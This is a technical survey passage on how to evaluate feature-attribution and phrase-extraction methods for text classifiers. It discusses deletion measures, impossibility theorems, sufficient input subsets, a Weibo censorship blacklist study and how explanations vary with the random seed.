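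Testing a method on a planted token gives stronger evidence than comparing its results with human judgement, because the researchers know which tokens the network needs. Networks can also learn similar shortcuts from real data. Earlier studies found that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignored the rest of the review. But a planted token is an unusually clear cue, so a method that finds it could still fail to divide the credit correctly among several weaker phrases.

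The experiments didn't include a convolutional network, and not every shortcut would work with one. One shortcut depends on the order of two tokens that can be up to 50 tokens apart. Max-pooling discards their order unless both fall within the same filter window, so a one-layer network with filters five words wide couldn't learn this rule. Its accuracy on the altered texts would show that it hadn't learned the rule before anyone blamed the attribution method. A short phrase of new tokens would be a better cue for such a network. One could then check the attributions against both the known cue and the exact slot scores.

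### Deletion tests in recent work

Despite the objections, deletion is still a standard way to compare attribution methods. *INTERPRETO*, a software library for transformers by Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), offers ten attribution methods and two measures of their faithfulness, deletion and insertion. Insertion starts with an empty text and adds the highest-ranked words first. Poché and colleagues also check their attributions on hand-built models. This check is similar to a planted-cue test and doesn't depend on how a trained network handles damaged text.

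Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, use two deletion measures to evaluate a new method for transformers. If y is the original probability of a class and ỹ is the probability after deleting the top k% of the words, the measures are averages over N texts:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ (y − ỹ)

LOdds(k) = (1/N) Σ log(ỹ / y)

The second measure has a misleading name, because it compares probabilities rather than odds. In the battery review, masking "very well" changes the measure by only −0.011, while the true log-odds fall by 0.36, as does the logit. Both measures therefore give little weight to changes in confident predictions.

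Han and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words first in one test and the lowest-ranked first in another, because earlier work showed that the order can change which method does best. Their method did best with both orders. With the highest-ranked words deleted first, its AOPC was on average 1.30 times that of the next-best method.

Part of this advantage may come from how the method selects its attribution maps. It first compares a text with different reference texts to create several maps. It then deletes the top words of each map one by one, measures how much the probability falls, and averages the maps with the largest falls. Han and colleagues therefore use one deletion test to choose the explanation and another to evaluate it. A planted cue would give more independent evidence that the chosen maps are faithful.

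### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can't reliably show how a model would respond to changes in its input. The results cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature receives the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

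Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question of whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output as a choice between two hypotheses. They judge a rule for choosing by its worst results over all the models that fit each hypothesis. If the class of models is rich enough, no rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because many models can have exactly the same attributions but respond to the change in opposite ways.

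Two tiny text convolutional networks show how this can happen. Suppose a text has one word, whose embedding is the single number 1. The first network has one filter with weight 1 and an output weight of 1, so its logit is 1. The second has two filters with weight 1, constants of 0 and −0.5, and output weights of 4 and −6, so its logit is 4 × 1 − 6 × 0.5 = 1. Both networks output 0 when the embedding is 0, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the word a score of 1 in both.

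If the embedding rises to 1.1, the first network's logit rises to 1.1, but the second network's falls to 4.4 − 3.6 = 0.8. The attribution doesn't distinguish the two networks, but gradient × input does, with scores of 1 and −2, because it depends only on the network's behaviour near the given text. Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods are unreliable even for infinitely small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. The gradient is reliable for such changes. The negative result doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

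The breakdown of a logit remains correct despite these results. In the battery review, the winning n-grams supply 2.8 and 0.8 of the 3.6. The theorem only limits what someone can conclude from such numbers about an altered text. It also concerns changes to a feature within a range that leaves out at least part of the baseline, whereas deleting a word often moves it all the way to the baseline. In the one-word example, deletion lowers both logits by 1, as the attribution indicates. The battery review shows that deletion can still be a problem for attributions when several words in a text can replace each other.

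*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for single features fail even for simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The result by Bilodeau and colleagues requires a class of models that can produce complicated piecewise linear functions. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. In the battery review, a group containing both "very well" and "great battery" could have its own deletion effect of 2.20, which the two separate effects don't show.

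In experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear attribution methods failed on average, not only in the worst case. They recommend deciding what to find out, then running the model on inputs changed to test it. Such a direct test can take many runs, since a 20-word text has more than a million possible combinations of masked words.

Much of this work is unnecessary for a one-layer text convolutional network. The score of a partly masked n-gram is the sum of its remaining slot scores plus the filter's constant. If one stores every word's slot scores for every filter, one can find each filter's new maximum and recalculate the logit without running the convolution again. Checking each filter's few highest-scoring n-grams would be enough to discover that "great battery" can replace "very well".

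## What a list of phrases leaves out

Gradient × input scored "great battery" at zero in the battery review, but when "very well" was masked, "great battery" took its place, so the prediction barely changed. A list of phrases can also leave out words that lower a score, many small contributions, combinations of distant phrases, and context outside a filter's window. Training the same network again may produce a different list.

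### Phrases that narrowly lose

A phrase that usually has the second-highest activation on a filter gets no credit, so it can be missing from the list even if the network would use it in hundreds of texts if the top phrase were removed.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, recover such phrases by repeated masking. They set a threshold for the network's output, then mask the words of a text one at a time, each time choosing the word whose masking lowers the output least. When every word is masked, they restore the words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form a "sufficient input subset", which is enough for the decision on its own. They then mask this subset and repeat the search on the remaining words until the output for those words falls below the threshold.

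Suppose the threshold for the battery review is a probability of 0.9, and "great" and "battery" contribute 2.0 and 1.3 to their joint score of 3.3. With zeros as the mask, the first search finds "very well", which alone gives a probability of 0.953. The second finds "great battery", at 0.933. The remaining words, "that works", reach only 0.802, so the search stops with both phrases on the list. The search requires many runs of the network because the number of runs for each subset grows with the square of the text's length.

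Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that the words supporting a class will easily be enough to predict it if the words against it are masked too. They call a set of supporting n-grams sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the other supporting n-grams are switched off and all the opposing ones stay active. An n-gram is necessary if switching it off changes the prediction. They switch off an n-gram by setting to zero the pooled score of every filter that selected it.

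In "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient for the network to predict that the answer is a number, but no n-gram was necessary. The network had filters one, two and three words wide, so overlapping n-grams probably supplied the same evidence. For "Not frightening in the least and very realistic", the network wrongly predicted "negative", and "not" was necessary for that prediction. Without "not", the network predicted "positive" and "very realistic" became necessary.

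However, switching off a filter can change a prediction when removing its phrase would not. Suppose the logit for "negative" in the battery review is 1. Switching off filter A leaves only filter B's 0.8 for "positive", so the prediction changes and "very well" counts as necessary. If the two words are masked instead, filter A selects "great battery", the logit for "positive" is 3.24, and the prediction stays the same. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze print individual sentences and give no figures for a whole dataset, so it is unclear how often their networks depended on a single n-gram.

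### Pooling a lower score

Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, concluded that the size of a filter's score has no apparent relation to its importance for the task. In a network based on Kim's, they replaced each filter's highest score with its second highest, third highest and so on, and accuracy varied without a clear pattern on five datasets.

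The paper doesn't say whether a new network was trained for each rank. If it was, the filters could have adapted to that rank. A filter three words wide usually covers "terrible" in three overlapping windows. If it gives the word a high score in every position, its three highest scores can all come from "terrible", so the third highest still detects the word. If the pooling was instead changed in an already trained network, similar accuracy at several ranks would suggest that the texts contain several n-grams with similar scores.

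Neither version shows that the winning n-grams are unimportant in an ordinary network, where only they reach the output layer. Removing them from the texts while keeping the trained network fixed would test their importance directly.

Madasu and Rao also looked at misclassified sentences in a network with single-word filters. In "it is also stupider", nearly half of the filters selected "is". But this count doesn't include the scores or the output weights. Every filter has to select one of the four words, so many of these selections may be accidental and have too little effect on the output to matter.

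### Negative and missing words

A list of winning phrases also leaves out negative evidence, the words or letters that keep scores down. Examples are "not" in "'m not pleased" and the stem of "gusta" in Godin and colleagues' example. These words and letters should be listed separately.

Some classes may have no phrases at all. For example, a network might predict "positive" whenever it detects no complaint. Carter and colleagues' method then returns nothing, because even a fully masked text reaches the threshold.

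In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested what an attribution method highlights when a class has no marker. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences. Half contained the name "John" and half had "James" in its place. In a second dataset, a random word replaced "James", so only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds, which set the order of the training texts, the dropout and the starting weights of the output layer. They compared the relevance scores from equally accurate copies.

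They measured stability as the average correlation between one copy's scores for a text and the mean scores of the other copies. This correlation was close to 1 when each class had its own name. For the class without a name, it fell to about 0.7, although the copies still classified every text correctly.

A correlation of 0.7 is high when the text contains no words that the explanations should highlight. Loncour and colleagues found that words at the beginning and end of the sentence, and around the replaced word, tended to score higher than the rest. A phrase list for this class could therefore contain much the same words after every training run, even though none of them distinguishes the class from the other one.

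### Many small contributions

A logit can also come mostly from contributions too small to list. Suppose three phrases each add 1.0, and 100 filters each add 0.05 through other n-grams. The logit is 8, but a list of the three phrases accounts for only 38% of it.

In 2021, Marzban and Crick, in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, measured how much information a short list of words can hold. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on IMDB film reviews, then ranked the 23,363 words in its vocabulary by

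importance(w) = Σ_f Σ_s ⟨w, f(s)⟩

Here w is the word's embedding and f(s) is the part of filter f for slot s, so the formula adds up the word's slot scores over all 32 filters and five slots of the first layer. It doesn't use the later layers, and a word that scores 3 on one filter and −3 on another gets zero. Marzban and Crick then trained new networks on reviews containing only some of the words:

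| Words kept | Number of words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.33% |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 1,169 | 84.42% |
| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.29% |
| All except the highest-ranked 5% | 22,194 | 74.52% |

The highest-ranked 5% of the words gave nearly full accuracy. The other 95% still gave 74.52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups therefore contain overlapping information, and a list of the first group would leave out many words that can also indicate sentiment. In a separate series of runs, the 117 highest-ranked words gave 74.62%.

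As with any retraining on reduced texts, these results describe the data more than the original network. The random words are also a weak baseline, because most words in a vocabulary are rare. Random words as frequent as the selected ones would be a fairer comparison. Marzban and Crick also removed stop words beforehand, which often include "not", so the networks may have had few negations to learn from.

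### A test with a known blacklist

Measuring what a list of phrases misses requires knowing what it should contain. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) could check this in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, because they knew which phrases were blacklisted. They submitted 28,386 posts about COVID-19, written in February 2020 on the Chinese social network Weibo, to Baidu's content-review service. The service gives a post a censorship probability of 1 only if it contains an entry from Baidu's blacklist, and it returns that entry. Ayers and colleagues trained a network to predict which posts would get a probability of 1, then checked whether its filters had found the blacklisted phrases.

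The network had eight filters of width 5 and eight of width 7, measured in Chinese characters, over embeddings from a small BERT model that stayed fixed during training. After max-pooling, a single output layer made the prediction. To encourage filters to learn different phrases, the training objective included a penalty for the most similar pair of filters in each layer:

penalty = λ · max_{f≠g} max(cor(a_f, a_g), 0)

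Here a_f contains filter f's activations for every n-gram in the posts, cor is the correlation, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Other penalties kept the filter weights small and pushed unneeded output weights towards zero.

The network classified 87% of the test posts correctly. Ayers and colleagues read the top n-grams of each filter and matched them with five of the blacklist's ten most common entries. For comparison, they used logistic regression on sequences of three words, limited to 16 sequences, and a topic model with 16 topics. They matched three entries with the regression and found no clear match for the topic model. The table combines these matches with the frequencies in the paper's appendix:

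| Blacklist entry | Share | Network | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan virus | 23.9% | yes | yes |
| Profiting from national disasters | 4.9% | yes | no |
| Anti-pneumonia | 3.7% | no | no |
| Deputy governor | 3.6% | no | possibly |
| Shinzo Abe | 3.5% | no | no |
| Jiang Chaoliang, with his party title | 2.7% | yes | yes |
| Inaction & local government | 2.4% | no | no |
| Provincial party secretary | 2.3% | yes | yes |
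| Governor | 1.9% | no | no |
| Shincheonji Church | 1.9% | yes | no |

The network's five entries add up to 35.7%, and "Wuhan virus" accounts for two thirds of that. All ten add up to 50.8%, so about half of the censorship came from less common entries. The main text describes the shares as percentages of censored posts, but the appendix describes them as percentages of justifications. If they refer to posts, 35.7% is an upper limit on the five entries' combined share, because one post can match several entries. For example, posts that give Jiang Chaoliang's title may also match "provincial party secretary".

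The regression's three entries add up to 28.9%. Its list also includes "Hubei Vice Governor Response", which Ayers and colleagues don't count but seems to correspond to "deputy governor". Including it would raise the regression's total to 32.5%, close to the network's. The network has a clearer advantage in prediction, since its filter activations explained more of the variation in censorship than the phrases or topics from the other two methods, and better predicted which new posts would be censored.

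### Why the network missed half of the common entries

Duplicate filters used up much of the network's capacity. Ten filters raised the probability of censorship, but four of them responded to "Wuhan virus" and three to profiting from disasters. The penalty compares filters only within a layer, so a filter of width 5 can copy one of width 7 without being penalized. It also didn't prevent duplicates of the same width. Another four filters gave nearly the same output for every post, and Ayers and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

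Frequency doesn't explain which entries the network found. It found "Shincheonji Church" but missed "anti-pneumonia", which was about twice as common. Perhaps "anti-pneumonia" was too similar to the many harmless phrases about fighting the epidemic for the network to tell them apart.

The two-part entry "inaction & local government" shows the problem with distant combinations. It applies only when a post contains both parts. A network with one output layer could imitate this rule by adding 2 to the logit for each part and using a constant of −3, so the logit is positive only when both are present. But a phrase list would then show two separate phrases and not that the rule requires both. Any other phrase that adds 2 could also replace one of them.

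One of the filters for "Wuhan virus" relied on context outside its window. In Chinese, the name of the Wuhan Institute of Virology begins with the four characters for "Wuhan virus", so naming the institute is enough to trigger the blacklist. For example, the service flagged a post about a poem on childhood that the institute had sent to its staff. The filter's top n-grams include "Party Committee of the Institute of Virology" and "Director of the Institute of Virology", without "Wuhan", and none of them would trigger this blacklist entry. BERT's vectors presumably carried information from characters outside the window, and Ayers and colleagues had to read the surrounding posts to match the filter with "Wuhan virus".

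Ayers and colleagues also knew the blacklist when they interpreted the filters. Someone without it might have concluded from the top n-grams that Baidu censors posts about the institute. They are confident that researchers would have found at least five of the common entries without the blacklist, but they didn't ask anyone who hadn't seen it to label the filters.

### Causes of a label and reasons of a network

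The blacklist determines which posts get a probability of 1, but the network may use other clues to predict which ones do. One filter lowered the probability of censorship for phrases such as "Come on country!" and "Waiting for the flowers to bloom in the spring". No blacklist entry has this effect, and posts with such phrases probably contain blacklisted phrases less often. A faithful description of the network should include this filter, even though it doesn't belong in a list of the causes of censorship.

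A blacklisted phrase may be missing from the extracted list because the network never learned to detect it or because the attribution method failed to find it. If the network never learned to detect "Shinzo Abe", a list without this name still describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't cover the whole blacklist. Planting a cue in the data and checking that the network has learned it, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does, would help distinguish the two cases.

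Carter and colleagues make a similar assumption about DNA, arguing that networks that accurately predict where particular proteins bind must reflect the biological mechanism. They trained 422 convolutional networks on this task and found that their sufficient input subsets matched the known binding patterns better than other methods' selections did. The assumption is plausible, but a network could also use correlated letters nearby, and a method that faithfully highlighted those letters would do worse in the comparison.

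### Complaints without a known answer

Ayers and colleagues also applied their method to customer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The network predicted whether the company would respond in time. They used 5,136 complaints with a timely response and 1,712 without. Accuracy was 0.76 and F1 was 0.33. If the test set had the same proportions, always predicting "timely" would give an accuracy of 0.75, so the network had learned little that helped it classify complaints.

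The network still produced a list of patterns that looks informative. Ayers and colleagues gave its 16 filters labels such as "payday loans", "banking processes" and "use of contractions". They then estimated the effect of each filter's activation on the response in the test data, leaving out four filters that hardly varied. Only three of the other 12 estimates had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The payday loans filter had the largest output weight, −0.94, but its estimated effect was −0.10, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.01.

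Some labels also cover only part of what a filter responds to. "Reference to phone calls/voicemails" fits "received a call from premium", but the same filter's top n-grams include "derogatory remark", a term from credit reports. Labels for the Weibo posts can at least be compared with the blacklist, but nobody has a list of the true reasons for late responses, so nobody can count the missing or wrong patterns. Ayers and colleagues recommend using such patterns to choose what to test in a controlled experiment.

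### Lists that change with the random seed

Ayers and colleagues retrained both networks on resampled data and found that accuracy was fairly stable. They didn't report whether the retrained networks yielded the same phrases, but named this as a subject for future work.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) studied this question for single texts. They trained convolutional networks and LSTMs ten times each on several datasets, changing only the seed. The convolutional networks used attention instead of plain max-pooling. Accuracy on IMDB was 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, yet on average 40% to 60% of the most important words in a text differed between seeds. Attention, gradients and LIME all showed the same tendency.

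To compare two sets of top words, A and B, they used the Jaccard distance:

J = (1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|) × 100%

If each set has ten words and they share five, there are 15 different words in total and the distance is 67%, although 50% of the words in each set changed. For comparison, two random selections of 20% of the words in a long text would differ in about 80% of their words.

Madhyastha and Jain see this as a problem with the models, because they expect the reasons for a decision to be similar whatever the seed. But two equally accurate networks may actually use different words, in which case a faithful method should give different explanations. Carter and colleagues compared a text convolutional network and an LSTM that both predicted ratings of a beer's aroma, and found that words sufficient for one network's prediction were usually not sufficient for the other's.

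Madhyastha and Jain also made the explanations more consistent by averaging the network's weights during training. This helps someone who can choose how to train the network, but it doesn't make the explanation of an existing network more accurate.

Some networks vary less. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes a convolutional network that looks for students who exploit a tutoring program instead of learning from it. Across many training runs, each starting from new random weights, only 5.2% of the filters with a precision above 0.3 were unique. The data were not text, and the design restricted what a filter could learn, which may have left fewer good solutions.

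In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Many features had a match in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

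Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's vectors far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically written descriptions of the unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of the stable features more often mentioned phrases. Together, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run, so they were not just noise, but each autoencoder divided those directions differently.

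Something similar could happen in a text convolutional network. One training run might produce a filter for "stopped working" and another for "quit working", while a second run might produce two filters that each respond to both phrases. Comparing the filters one by one would suggest that the patterns had changed, although both networks detect the same complaints. Stability is therefore worth measuring for groups of phrases as well as for single filters.

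### What to report with a list

These gaps suggest publishing at least three measurements with any list of patterns: the share of texts it matches, its agreement with the network, and its stability across random seeds. The invented figures below show why reporting only one is not enough. Both lists describe a network that labels 70% of new reviews "negative". To predict the network's label for a review, one adds up the contributions of the listed patterns that appear in it, or answers "negative" if none do.

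| Measure | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a listed pattern among the winning n-grams | 96% | 64% |
| Share of the evidence for the predicted class | 15% | 48% |
| Same class as the network | 71% | 86% |
| Retrained networks with the pattern, on average | 90% | 60% |

List 1 might consist of common phrases such as "of the". It matches nearly every review and is very stable, but its predictions agree with the network only slightly more often than always answering "negative" would. List 2 explains much more of the network's behaviour, although it matches fewer reviews and some of its patterns come from a single training run.

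Agreement should be measured on new texts and reported separately for each class, because a default class can have high agreement without any patterns. To find a pattern in a retrained network, one can run the original and retrained networks on the same texts and look for a filter whose pooled scores are similar to the original filter's. Comparing filter weights directly works only if the networks share embeddings.

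Carter and colleagues' stopping rule suggests a further check, masking every listed phrase in each text and running the network again. If the prediction stays the same in, say, 40% of the texts, the remaining words were enough for the decision in those texts, and the list omits at least some of the evidence the network can use.
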